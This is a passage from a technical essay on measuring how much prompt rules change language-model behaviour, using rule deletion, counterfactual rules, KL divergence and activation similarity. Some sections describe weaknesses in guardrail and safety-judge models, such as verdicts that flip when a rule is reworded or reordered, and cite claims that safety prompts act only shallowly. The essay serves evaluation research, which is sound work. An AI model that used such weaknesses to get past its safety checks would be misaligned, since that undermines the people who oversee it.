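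*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested deletion on guardrail models, which classify a conversation as safe or unsafe according to a list of policy rules. Three models were run with the full list, with no list, and with the list minus only any rules that an unsafe conversation violated. In the last condition, the correct verdict changes from unsafe to safe because the remaining rules permit the conversation.

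Removing the whole list of rules and removing only the violated rule led to different conclusions about how much the models depend on their policies. Without any list, all three models called nearly everything safe. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell below 6%, which suggests that each model depends heavily on its policy.

| Model | F1 with the full list | Verdicts that flipped to safe when only the violated rule was removed | Verdict consistency when the list was shuffled |
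|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 55.1% | 82% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three models built as a guardrail, had the highest F1 score and the lowest flip rate. In most cases it still called a conversation unsafe after the rule the conversation violated was removed. It flagged nothing without a list of rules, but its verdict often did not depend on which rules were in the list.

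A flip rate can flatter a lenient model, depending on how the researchers count. A model that called every conversation safe would score 100% if "safe after the deletion" were enough to count as a flip. Li, Zhao and Xiao describe their figure as the share of unsafe samples whose verdict correctly flips to safe, without specifying what happened to samples that the model had already judged safe. Other scores in the paper allow a partial check. If a model has accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$, the violations that it correctly flags make up this share of all test cases:

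$$\frac{F\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63.05% and F1 of 26.88% imply that it correctly flagged 6.8% of the test cases as violations. DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version of the guardrail, correctly flagged 23.0% of the same cases, so at least that many are violations. Qwen3-4B therefore judged at least seven in ten violations safe when it had the full list of rules. If those verdicts counted as flips, its flip rate should be at least 70%, unless deleting a rule turned some safe verdicts unsafe. The reported rate is 64%, so cases the model already judged safe with the full list probably do not count as flips.

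This inference is tentative because it assumes that the deletion test and the published scores used the same cases. The F1 scores match, but the paper reports that accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points without the list, which doesn't fit because Qwen3-4B had only 6.8 points of correct flags to lose.

Even if the flip rates exclude cases that were already safe, they are hard to compare across models. Qwen3-4B's 64% would cover only the few violations it caught, which were probably the most obvious ones, while DynaGuard-8B correctly flagged nearly three times as many. A fairer comparison would use only the conversations that both models flagged with the full list. Anyone repeating the test should report all four combinations of verdicts before and after the deletion, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer. They should also separately delete a rule that the conversation did not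 violate. The verdict should then stay unsafe, so the share of verdicts that change shows how many flips come from merely disturbing the list.

Shuffling the list gives a rough idea of that share, because the content stays the same. On a different set of conversations, Qwen3-4B's verdicts were 79.6% consistent across orderings. Sampling noise can't explain this, since repeated runs of that model gave almost identical accuracy. Shuffling lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23% but raised that of another guardrail, GuardReasoner-3B, from 60.70% to 67.07%. If reordering the rules changes a model's behaviour about as much as deleting one does, the change after deletion is not good evidence that the rule has an effect.

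### The opposite rule

Reversing a rule keeps its subject, its length and often most of its wording. If the model's behaviour also reverses, something in the instruction must have directed it. Comparing a rule with its opposite is a sensitive test, but it exaggerates the rule's effect because the opposite rule has an effect of its own. In the earlier example, the prohibition raised the share of replies that state no price from 88% to 92%. If that share were 10% under "Always state prices", the gap between the two rules would be 82 points, of which the prohibition would contribute 4.

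This exaggeration can be an advantage when steering a model. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of contrast as guidance, subtracting a model's predictions under a deliberately spoiled instruction from those under the original. The spoiled instructions ranged from the original with random words inserted to a request for the opposite. The opposite instruction moved predictions furthest from those under the original and gave the largest and most consistent improvement in performance. But a comparison prompt that produces the largest difference is a poor baseline for estimating how much a rule does, because it exaggerates the rule's effect.

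The opposite rule is better suited to showing whether a model takes any notice of an instruction's direction. Farajidizaji and Raina, whose reversed reading questions appeared earlier, define an instruction-following failure rate for this purpose. If $y$ is the correct answer to a question, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer under the conflicting one, then

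$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y) = \frac{|\{\hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\} \cap \{\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y\}|}{|\{\hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\}|}$$

The rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly when asked to, because a model that cannot do a task will look obedient when told to get it wrong. For example, in another experiment, the smallest model had to solve MultiArith arithmetic problems and return twice the answer. Across all problems, it returned the undoubled answer only 14.81% of the time, which makes it look fairly obedient. But it could solve just 8.70% of the problems under the standard instruction, and on those it returned the undoubled answer 60.69% of the time. The 60.69% figure is an average over three wordings, each with only about 16 solved problems out of 180.

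On RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions with four options each, the failure rate falls steeply with model size.

| Parameters | Accuracy when asked for the correct option | Failure rate when asked for an incorrect option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15% | 95.72% |
| 2 billion | 81.11% | 97.97% |
| 4 billion | 90.62% | 80.74% |
| 9 billion | 92.76% | 25.09% |
| 27 billion | 95.01% | 4.15% |

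The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate is almost exactly what random guessing among four options would give. The model probably wasn't guessing, but this rate alone does not show that it was avoiding the correct option. The largest model's rate, 4.15%, is low enough to show that it was. Chance levels differ between tasks, so a failure rate should always appear next to the rate for random answers.

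A low failure rate also means different things for different rules. On a multiple-choice question, any option other than the correct one obeys the reversed instruction. In the doubling task, the failure rate counts only replies that repeat the original answer, so a model that returned three times the answer, or nonsense, would not count as failing. Measuring the rule effect for such a task requires checking for the doubled number.

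The steep fall also comes from a single family of models, and it did not occur in every experiment. On MultiArith, the rate rose from 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.73% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Reversed instructions are unusual and conflict with a strong habit, so a small model that doesn't follow "choose an incorrect option" might still follow an ordinary rule about format or tone.

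### One formula with three comparison prompts

Lee and colleagues tested how much the comparison prompt matters. They gave six models a passage and a question, and applied the same contrast formula with three prompts on the "without" side. In the first, they left out the passage, as in context-aware decoding. In the second, they replaced it with a passage belonging to a different question. In the third, they kept the correct passage but told the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge.

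The questions came with two kinds of passage. Ordinary passages agree with the facts, so a model can often answer correctly from memory. "Counterfactual" passages contradict the facts, for example by swapping one name for another, so the model must use the passage to give the answer it contains. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with ordinary sampling. The paper's settings of 1 and 2 correspond to guidance strengths of γ = 2 and γ = 3 here.

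| Comparison prompt | Counterfactual passages, γ = 2 | Ordinary passages, γ = 2 | Counterfactual passages, γ = 3 | Ordinary passages, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage missing | +7.8 | −2.1 | +8.0 | −7.7 |
| Another question's passage | +5.8 | −0.3 | +5.7 | −4.2 |
| Opposite directive | +4.5 | +0.8 | +5.8 | 0.0 |

Comparing against the prompt without the passage produced the largest gains where the model's memory was wrong and the largest losses where it was right. In one example, the passage describes the two longest winning streaks of a women's basketball team, one of them 111 games, and the question asks how many games in a row the team has won. Ordinary sampling gave "111", but contrasting with the prompt without the passage changed the answer to "two". A likely reason is that the model already gave "111" a high probability from memory, so adding the passage could raise it only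 a little, while it made "two" far more probable.

The rates at which the method broke correct answers support this explanation. They cover correct answers that appeared in an ordinary passage, with each method at the strength that worked best in development. When the comparison prompt left out the passage, the contrast broke 15.1% of the answers the model also knew from memory and 11.5% of those it didn't. Remembered answers broke less often than the others when the comparison prompt used another question's passage (9.0% against 9.9%) or the opposite directive (7.1% against 9.1%). A comparison prompt that still contains some passage apparently makes the model rely less on memory, so the subtraction penalises remembered answers less.

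Breaking answers that the model already knew is a fault in a steering method, but a small log-ratio on those answers is the correct result for a measurement, because the passage did little to make them more probable. A small log-ratio is also correct for a rule that asks for something the model does by default. The comparison prompt that works best for steering may therefore not be the best one for a test.

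The best comparison prompt for steering also varies by model. On Yi-1.5-9B, which was not among the six, using the opposite directive as the comparison lowered the average score from 67.9 to 56.1, while using another question's passage raised it slightly, to 68.2. Because these scores reflect the quality of guided answers rather than the size of the difference between the two distributions, they show that the comparison prompt matters but not which one measures a passage's influence most accurately.

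### A counterfactual rule

A counterfactual rule changes the correct answer while the request and the facts stay the same. Suppose a shop's assistant has the rule "Grant refunds up to 30 days after purchase", and a customer asks for a refund on day 20. The assistant should grant it, but if the rule allowed only 14 days, it should refuse. The two prompts have the same length, tone, position and subject, and differ only in the number of days, so a change in the reply must come from that number.

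The table shows invented results for two assistants on many such requests, all made on day 20.

| Limit in the rule | Correct answer | Assistant A grants | Assistant B grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | none defined | 90% | 90% |
| 30 days | grant | 95% | 95% |
| 25 days | grant | 94% | 95% |
| 14 days | refuse | 15% | 88% |

With the 30-day rule, both assistants have a compliance rate of 95% and a rule effect of 5 points. Someone who compared the rule only with an empty prompt would conclude that it barely affects either one. The 14-day rule shows that Assistant A applies whatever limit the prompt contains, and that Assistant B grants nearly everyone a refund. A model's behaviour can therefore depend strongly on a rule's content even when the rule effect is small, if the rule matches what the model would do anyway.

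The 25-day row is a control that changes the number without changing the correct answer, so it would expose a model that reacts to any edit. Requests on day 10 and day 40 are also controls, because both limits allow the first and rule out the second. Counting a pair as correct only if both answers are correct also helps, because an assistant that always grants refunds gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs.

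Many rules have no number to change, but most have something else to swap. "Answer in French" can become "Answer in German", and a ban on stating prices can become a ban on stating delivery dates. The replacement should be about as plausible as the original. A 14-day refund period is common, but a three-hour one is strange enough that a model might question or ignore it, and the comparison would then also measure the effect of the strangeness.

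*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that helped a user draft a marketing email that came close to deception. GPT-5.4-mini correctly judged this unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a more lenient one. The paper also reports a case where replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" changed Claude Haiku's verdict from unsafe to safe. A flip under a counterfactual rule is therefore convincing evidence that a model responds to the rule's meaning only if rewordings that keep the meaning seldom cause flips.

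Zhang and colleagues instead try to make prior knowledge useless. Each of their 1,000 conversations comes with three policies. The first consists of independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, which can reverse the outcome for the same conversation. The third rewrites the policy in fictional concepts that no model could have met in training. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases with the first policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Reliance on familiar ideas about safety may explain part of the final drop. But the fictional policies were also longer, averaging 33.0 rules rather than 28.7, and the model had to learn new terms before applying the rules. A counterfactual rule avoids these complications because it leaves the difficulty of the task almost unchanged.

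This test is easily confused with one that keeps the rule fixed and varies the facts. Under the 30-day rule, an assistant should grant a refund on day 20 and refuse one on day 40. An assistant that does both might be applying the rule, or it might have learned in training that shops usually stop giving refunds after about a month, in which case it would give the same answers without the rule.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, are unusually clear about this limitation in their results. Their model, Certo, scores a menu of possible actions against a text that contains both the rules and the situation, and does not write replies. They trained one version, which encodes the text and the actions separately, on pairs of situations that differ in a single condition. A typical policy tells the model to release a payment, but to deny it if the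 request is past the deadline. One situation in the pair is within the deadline and the other is past it.

The trained model chose the correct action for both situations in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, up from 30% before this training. It also did well on some types of rule that it had not trained on. However, the exception has the same content in both halves of a pair, so a model that had learned to connect "past the deadline" with denial could answer both correctly without using the rule. Rajput and colleagues therefore do not claim that Certo follows rules. They say they have not yet run the missing experiment, which would keep the facts and the menu fixed and change only the rule, with deleted and shuffled rules as baselines.

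Their results on rules written by people give some reason for doubt. On 36 short cases, the trained version chose correctly 50% of the time, the same as before training. A version that reads the rules and each action together was correct 86% of the time. The training may have taught the model only the patterns in its artificial examples, or the model may have learned to use simple rules but not to handle the more varied language of real ones. There are also too few cases to rule out a modest improvement.

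## Turning the difference between distributions into a number

At every position in a reply, each token in the vocabulary has a log-ratio. To compare two rules, or a rule with a placebo, an evaluator has to reduce these log-ratios to a single number. Several formulas do this, but they weight the tokens differently and can rank two rules in opposite orders.

### Four measures on three tokens

Take the earlier example of the rule "Answer only in French". The tokens "La", "Paris" and "The" start the reply with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the rule, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without it. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the log-ratios, weighting each token by its probability with the rule:

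$$\text{KL}(\text{with} \,\|\, \text{without}) = \sum_v p_{\text{with}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}(v)}{p_{\text{without}}(v)} = 0.6(1.10) + 0.3(0) + 0.1(-1.61) = 0.50$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them gives 0.59 nats.

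The order matters most for prohibitions. If a ban removes a behaviour that 12% of replies used to show and leaves the relative proportions of all other replies unchanged, the divergence from "with" to "without" is only ln(1/0.88), or 0.13 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the model with the rule never produces the banned replies that the model without it does. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so a real result would be finite, but it could be very large. The first direction is therefore more sensitive to behaviour that a rule introduces, while the second is more sensitive to behaviour that it suppresses.

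Jensen-Shannon divergence treats both distributions alike. It compares each one with their average, $m$, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\text{with} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\text{without} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the result is 0.125 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used this measure to compare first-token distributions under prompts with and without information about the user's identity. The paper used it instead of KL because it is symmetric, cannot exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats) and stays stable when the distributions barely overlap.

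Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.40. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It also limits the rule effect, because the difference in compliance measured by any pass/fail check on the outputs can't exceed the total variation. Here, a check that uses only the first token could measure an effect of at most 40 percentage points.

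| Measure | Value in the example | Possible range | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, with to without | 0.50 | 0 to infinity | Behaviour that the rule introduces |
| KL, without to with | 0.59 | 0 to infinity | Behaviour that the rule suppresses |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.125 | 0 to 0.69 | Comparing many rules on a bounded scale |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0 to 1 | Setting a ceiling on the rule effect |

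It is hard to tell whether 0.50 nats is a lot without something to compare it with. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) measured how a model's predictions within a fixed text change when the text appears as a system, user or assistant message. For comparison, it also kept the text in a user message and changed one word in the sentence before it, such as "hospital's record" to "school's record", for 32 pairs of words. An evaluator could likewise measure the KL from changing a neutral word in the system prompt and report the rule's KL as a multiple of that.

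### Scoring fixed texts

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues developed a measure for machine translation, where a system may need earlier sentences to translate the current one. A German translator, for example, has to know what "it" refers to before choosing between *er*, *sie* and *es*. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021), they scored existing human translations with and without the earlier sentences and averaged the log-ratios. They called the result conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI:

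$$\text{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P_{\text{with}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{without}}(y_i)}$$

Each $y_i$ is a reference text that the model did not write. Both probabilities come from the same model, so differences between models cannot affect the score.

The first sentence of context raised CXMI the most, and further sentences added less. Earlier sentences of the translation helped slightly more than earlier sentences of the original, and a stronger, pretrained model made almost no use of the latter. Fernandes and colleagues also checked the scores against a test in which the model had to pick the correct pronoun. CXMI was higher where the model chose correctly only with the context, but the correlation was 0.37. This modest correlation is unsurprising, since context can help with many words besides pronouns.

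To test a rule this way, an evaluator could write replies that obey it and measure how much more probable the rule makes them. Unlike KL, the result can be negative, which means the rule makes obedient replies less probable. Using fixed texts also removes sampling noise and lets the evaluator test several rules on the same material. But the model might never write these replies. A rule could make a reply a thousand times more probable and still leave it so rare that no user would see it.

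In the French example, the replies "La" and "Paris est" each have a log-ratio of 1.10, so a reference set of these two replies has a CXMI of 1.10. The KL over whole replies is only 0.74 because it also includes the English replies that the model still writes with the rule in place.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applied the same formula to single words to find where context matters. Sorting words by their scores across 14 language pairs revealed expected cases, such as pronouns and polite forms of address, as well as the choice of verb form, which, according to the paper, earlier work had not addressed. Scoring and sorting the words in replies that follow a rule would similarly show which parts of a reply the rule affects.

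Fixed texts can also give a rough estimate of KL itself. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) approximates the KL between two models by half the variance of the log-ratio over a shared set of texts. The same calculation can compare one model under two prompts, but it is accurate only when the distributions are close. In the three-token example, it gives 0.37 nats if the texts come from the model with the rule (the true value is 0.50) and 0.60 if they come from the model without it (the true value is 0.59).

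### Persuasion scores

When a question has a short answer, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the possible answers directly, without reference texts. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines a context's persuasion score as the KL divergence from the answer distribution with the context to the one without it. Averaging the score over many contexts gives the question's susceptibility, which measures how easily context changes the answer.

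They tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and other things. Statements about the subject of the question had significantly higher persuasion scores than irrelevant ones for 95% to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model. Adding "Definitely" to a statement tended to raise its score for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones. For 73 of the 122 kinds of open question, one of the larger models was less susceptible when the question was about something real than when it was about something invented. A rule may likewise have less effect on requests where the model has a strong tendency to respond in a certain way, so the choice of test requests could affect the score.

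The persuasion score does not show which way the answer moved. A context that makes the model's original answer more likely can score as highly as one that changes the answer. This may be one reason for a weak result in Du and colleagues' validation of the score. They compared contexts whose claim the model repeated with contexts that left its original answer in place. The first group scored significantly higher for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions.

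Nguyen, Du and colleagues added a direction in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025). Their targeted persuasion score requires the evaluator to name a target answer and to say how far every other answer is from it. The score is the distance to the target without the context minus the distance with it:

$$\text{score} = W(p_{\text{without}}, \text{target}) - W(p_{\text{with}}, \text{target})$$

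$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If the target is a single answer, $W$ is the average distance of the model's answers from that answer.

Suppose a model rates a film 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. One review moves half the probability from 7 to 8, and another moves half from 7 to 2. If 8 and 2 were equally unlikely before the reviews, both changes give the same KL divergence. The targeted score, with distances divided by the length of the scale, is 0.06 for the first review and −0.28 for the second.

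If every wrong answer counts as equally far from the target, the score equals the change in the target's probability. When the target is "a reply that obeys the rule", this change is the rule effect, calculated from probabilities instead of counts. In the French example, 87% of replies are in French with the rule and 29% without it, so the score is 0.58.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, and varied the position of the negative one. The negative review lowered the targeted score more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle. The ratings the models gave, which were their most probable answers, did not show this pattern.

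Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is close to a test of a rule. Researchers who use a model to label political texts often put technical definitions in the prompt, expecting the model to apply them. The experiment measured whether such definitions moved a model's left-to-right ratings of British party manifestos towards those of experts. The score for this movement averaged 0.016 for 3,623 sentences on economic issues and 0.011 for 785 on social issues, so the net shift was tiny. Individual ratings moved much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for social sentences. A KL averaged over sentences would have included movement in both directions and made the definitions look influential.

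The targeted score requires a finite list of answers, so free-form replies have to be sorted into categories first. Both sets of experiments also used only the next token, which is a problem when two answers begin with the same token.

### Estimating KL over whole replies

The KL over whole replies is the average log-ratio of all possible replies, weighted by their probability with the rule. There are far too many to list, so the evaluator has to sample:

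1. Generate several replies to a request with the rule in the prompt.
2. Score each finished reply under both prompts and add up its log-ratios, including that of the token that ends the reply.
3. Average the totals over the replies, then over the requests.

The probabilities used for scoring have to be computed with the same settings as the sampling. If the software samples at a temperature of 0.7, for example, both sets of logits should be divided by 0.7 before the softmax. Estimating the reverse KL requires replies generated without the rule.

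This plain estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the French example, the true value is 0.74, but a reply that starts "La" contributes 1.10 and one that starts "The" contributes −1.61. A small sample that happens to contain many English replies can therefore give a negative estimate, even though the true KL is never negative.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a less noisy estimate. The plain estimate uses only the log-ratio of the sampled token at each position in a reply, although the model has already computed the probability of every possible next token. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate uses all of these probabilities to calculate the exact KL at each position and adds up the values, so the only remaining randomness is in which reply is sampled.

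In the French example, the exact KL is 0.50 at the first token. The second token adds 0.79 after "Paris" and nothing after "La" or "The".

| Reply begins | Share of replies with the rule | Plain estimate | Rao-Blackwellised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "La" | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| "Paris est" | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| "Paris is" | 0.03 | −1.95 | 1.29 |
| "The" | 0.10 | −1.61 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.74 |
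| Standard deviation | | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Both columns have the same average, but the plain method would need nearly seven times as many replies to be equally precise. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate also cannot be negative, because it is a sum of exact KL values.

Amini and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average and never has a higher variance than the plain one. They tested it by comparing GPT-2, a small, old language model, before and after training to write positive film reviews. The average KL over 512 prompts was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of that average was 0.16 for the plain estimate and 0.11 for theirs, an improvement equivalent to having about twice as many samples. With ten samples per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03. The proofs also apply to one model under two prompts, though the size of the gain will depend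 on the rule.

Those standard deviations are small partly because they are for an average over 512 prompts. If the errors were independent and similar in size, the plain estimate from one reply to one prompt would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, more than half of the quantity being measured. An estimate from a test of ten requests would probably be very noisy.

A popular alternative, used in many software libraries for training language models, adds a correction term that keeps every sample's contribution from being negative. It did much worse in the same experiment, giving an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54 with one sample per prompt. The correction contains the ratio of a reply's probability without the training to its probability with it, which becomes very large for replies that the training made very rare. A strong prohibition also makes some replies very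 rare, so this method is a poor choice for testing one.

### Style changes and single decisive tokens

A large KL can come entirely from style. Suppose the price rule also makes the support assistant more formal, so that the share of replies opening with "Thank you for your question" rises from 1% to 99%. That change alone contributes 4.5 nats. The fall in the share of replies that state a price, from 12% to 8%, amounts to only 0.008 nats when measured on its own. The KL over whole replies would be at least 4.5 nats even if the rule had no effect on leaked prices.

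Testing an irrelevant rule written in the same formal tone would show how much of the KL divergence comes from style. Another solution is to compare only the share of replies that obey the rule when it is present and when it is absent. This ignores changes in style, but it requires a checker to decide whether each reply obeys the rule.

The opposite problem occurs when a rule changes one decisive token. Suppose a rule lowers the probability that a reply opens with "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.05, with "No" as the only alternative. This reverses the assistant's answer and adds 2.65 nats to the total. If the rest of the reply only explains the opening word, the other log-ratios are close to zero. Over a 200-token reply, the average is then 0.013 nats per token, which looks negligible.

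*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* takes the median KL over the positions in each text. A median suits a study of how a role affects predictions throughout a passage, because a few extreme positions cannot dominate it. The median would be almost zero for the yes-or-no rule, so a test of a rule should report the total KL for the reply and the KL at the positions where the rule has the most effect.

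### Text that already carries the rule

Once a reply has settled into French, the French rule has little further effect on its tokens. Adding up the log-ratios from the start of the reply still captures the rule's effect, because the total includes the tokens that settled the language, but scoring that starts partway through can miss it. Suppose a conversation has run for five turns with the French rule in place, and the evaluator then deletes the rule and scores only the sixth reply. The five French replies are still in the prompt, so the log-ratio may be close to zero. It correctly measures what the rule adds to that history. To measure the rule's effect since the conversation began, the evaluator has to generate the earlier replies again without the rule.

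Models that reason before they answer raise the same difficulty within a single reply. The invented shop assistant grants 90% of refund requests on day 20 without any rule but refuses 85% of them when its prompt sets a 14-day limit. Its reasoning might include the sentence "The limit is 14 days and this is day 20, so I should refuse." After that sentence, the probability of a refusal might be 0.99 with the rule and 0.98 without it, a log-ratio of 0.01. The log-ratio of the overall refusal rates is ln(0.85/0.10), or 2.14. Scoring only the visible answer after that reasoning would therefore miss nearly all of the rule's effect.

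If the evaluator can see the reasoning, the solution is to score it together with the answer. That total also includes every change in how the model reasons, so it may be much larger than the change in the answers. The probability of the answer alone is an average over all the reasoning that might have come before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{reasoning}} P(\text{reasoning})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning})$$

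To estimate this average, the evaluator has to generate new reasoning many times under each prompt and compare the final answers. This is also the only option when the provider hides the reasoning.

### Changes inside the network

An evaluator with access to a model's internals could compare its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of its outputs. Usama and Chang did this in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), running 17 models on 100 general queries with 20 different system prompts and with none. For each layer, they computed a similarity score called centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when the activations for the tokens have the same pattern of relationships under both prompts. They then calculated the share of layers that scored below 0.95.

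The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format, such as bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Professional domain, such as law | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety prompts and minimal ones was not statistically significant. A prompt that removed all restrictions affected the same layers as prompts that imposed them, and the average correlation between the two patterns was 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that models process safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and they think this explains why users can so often get around them.

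Their data do not show that safety prompts have little effect on behaviour. The queries covered facts, reasoning and creative writing. A safety rule would not apply to most of them, so a model that follows the rule perfectly should answer those as usual. The study also did not measure whether models refused harmful requests, so we cannot tell from it how the small change in activations relates to compliance.

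The correlation of 0.997 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that restrictive and permissive prompts change similarity in the same layers. They could still push the activations in opposite directions. Usama and Chang note that equal similarity scores do not imply equal activations. They also cite earlier work suggesting that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, so a change too small to lower the similarity score much might be enough to make a model refuse.

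The study does find that models whose activations changed in more layers also gave more varied replies across the 20 prompts, as measured by word overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But this compares models with one another, so it does not show that a rule that changes few layers within one model has a small effect. Even between models, the relationship is loose. Activations changed in 4.2% of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers and 68.8% of OLMo-2-7B's, but their output variation scores were 0.49 and 0.68.

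A further experiment replaced the activations in the most affected layers with those from a run without a system prompt, then measured the share of lines that looked like computer code in replies to ten programming requests. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the share more than replacing activations in the least affected layers did. The result is good evidence that the affected layers matter for format, but little evidence about safety rules. Activation similarity can help locate where a prompt acts, but an evaluator still needs the outputs to find out whether a rule changes behaviour.

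### Which providers supply token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can obtain the full next-token distribution, but commercial providers supply much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every model endpoint on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned them for the 5 most probable tokens at each position, xAI for 8 and the other providers for 20. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also found in its survey that 20 was a common limit, with at most 5 for the Qwen models that Alibaba supports.

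Whether OpenAI's models supply log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user of the company's developer forum reported that its reasoning models had not supplied them since o1-preview. Later models can supply them with reasoning turned off. One user obtained them this way from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but according to the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the list came back empty when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. According to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that log-probabilities were unavailable through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. This does not establish whether Google's own interface supplied them.

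These are users' reports about particular versions, and access can change with any release. A one-token request to the exact model and settings is the most reliable check. If log-probabilities are available only with reasoning turned off, the test may measure a different configuration from the one customers use.

Scoring a finished reply requires the model's probability for each token in it. Some interfaces return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, so they cannot score a supplied reply directly. They can still provide the first-token distribution under each prompt. If an interface also lets the evaluator supply the start of a reply, the evaluator can obtain the distributions at later positions by generating one token at a time, but this takes a separate request for each position.

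Truncated lists can badly distort the result. Suppose an interface returned only the top two tokens in the French example. The list with the rule would contain "La" (0.6) and "Paris" (0.3), and the list without it would contain "The" (0.5) and "Paris" (0.3). If an evaluator keeps "Paris", the only token on both lists, and pools everything else as "other", both prompts give 0.3 and 0.7, so the estimated KL is zero, when the true value is 0.50. If the evaluator instead treats unlisted tokens as impossible, the estimate is infinite, because "La" would have a probability of zero without the rule.

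Calculating limits is safer. Without the rule, the probabilities of the listed tokens add up to 0.8, so "La" can have a probability of at most 0.2. Its log-ratio is therefore at least ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and the total variation is at least 0.40. With a real vocabulary, a token missing from the list also can't be more probable than the last listed token.

Lists of 20 tokens will often be long enough for a single position. In the high-divergence cases that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* examined, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But those cases covered only the first token of a reply, and the tokens that contribute most to the divergence may not be in the top 20 under both prompts. Small errors at each position can also add up over a long reply. An evaluator with only short lists may learn more by comparing compliance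 rates in sampled replies, which requires no token probabilities.

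## What raising the guidance strength reveals

A rule that a model often breaks may still shift the next-token probabilities towards obedience, but too little to change most replies. Guidance multiplies any such shift, so raising the guidance strength, γ, can help show whether there is one.

The evaluator first runs the same requests with the comparison prompt alone (γ = 0) and with ordinary decoding under the rule (γ = 1), then raises γ in small steps. At each step, they record the compliance rate and anything the rule should not affect, such as accuracy, fluency and the handling of requests outside its scope. Either result can mislead, but if compliance rises, the rule was probably shifting the distribution in the right direction too weakly. If compliance stays flat, the difference between the two distributions may contain nothing that guidance can use.

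### Reading the curve

The simplest case is a reply that depends on one choice between an obedient token and a disobedient one. The odds of obedience are the probability of obeying divided by the probability of disobeying. Guidance changes them as follows:

$$\text{odds}_\gamma = \text{odds}_{\text{without}} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{with}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

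The table applies this formula to four invented rules.

| Rule | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 15% | 37% | 66% |
| No effect | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
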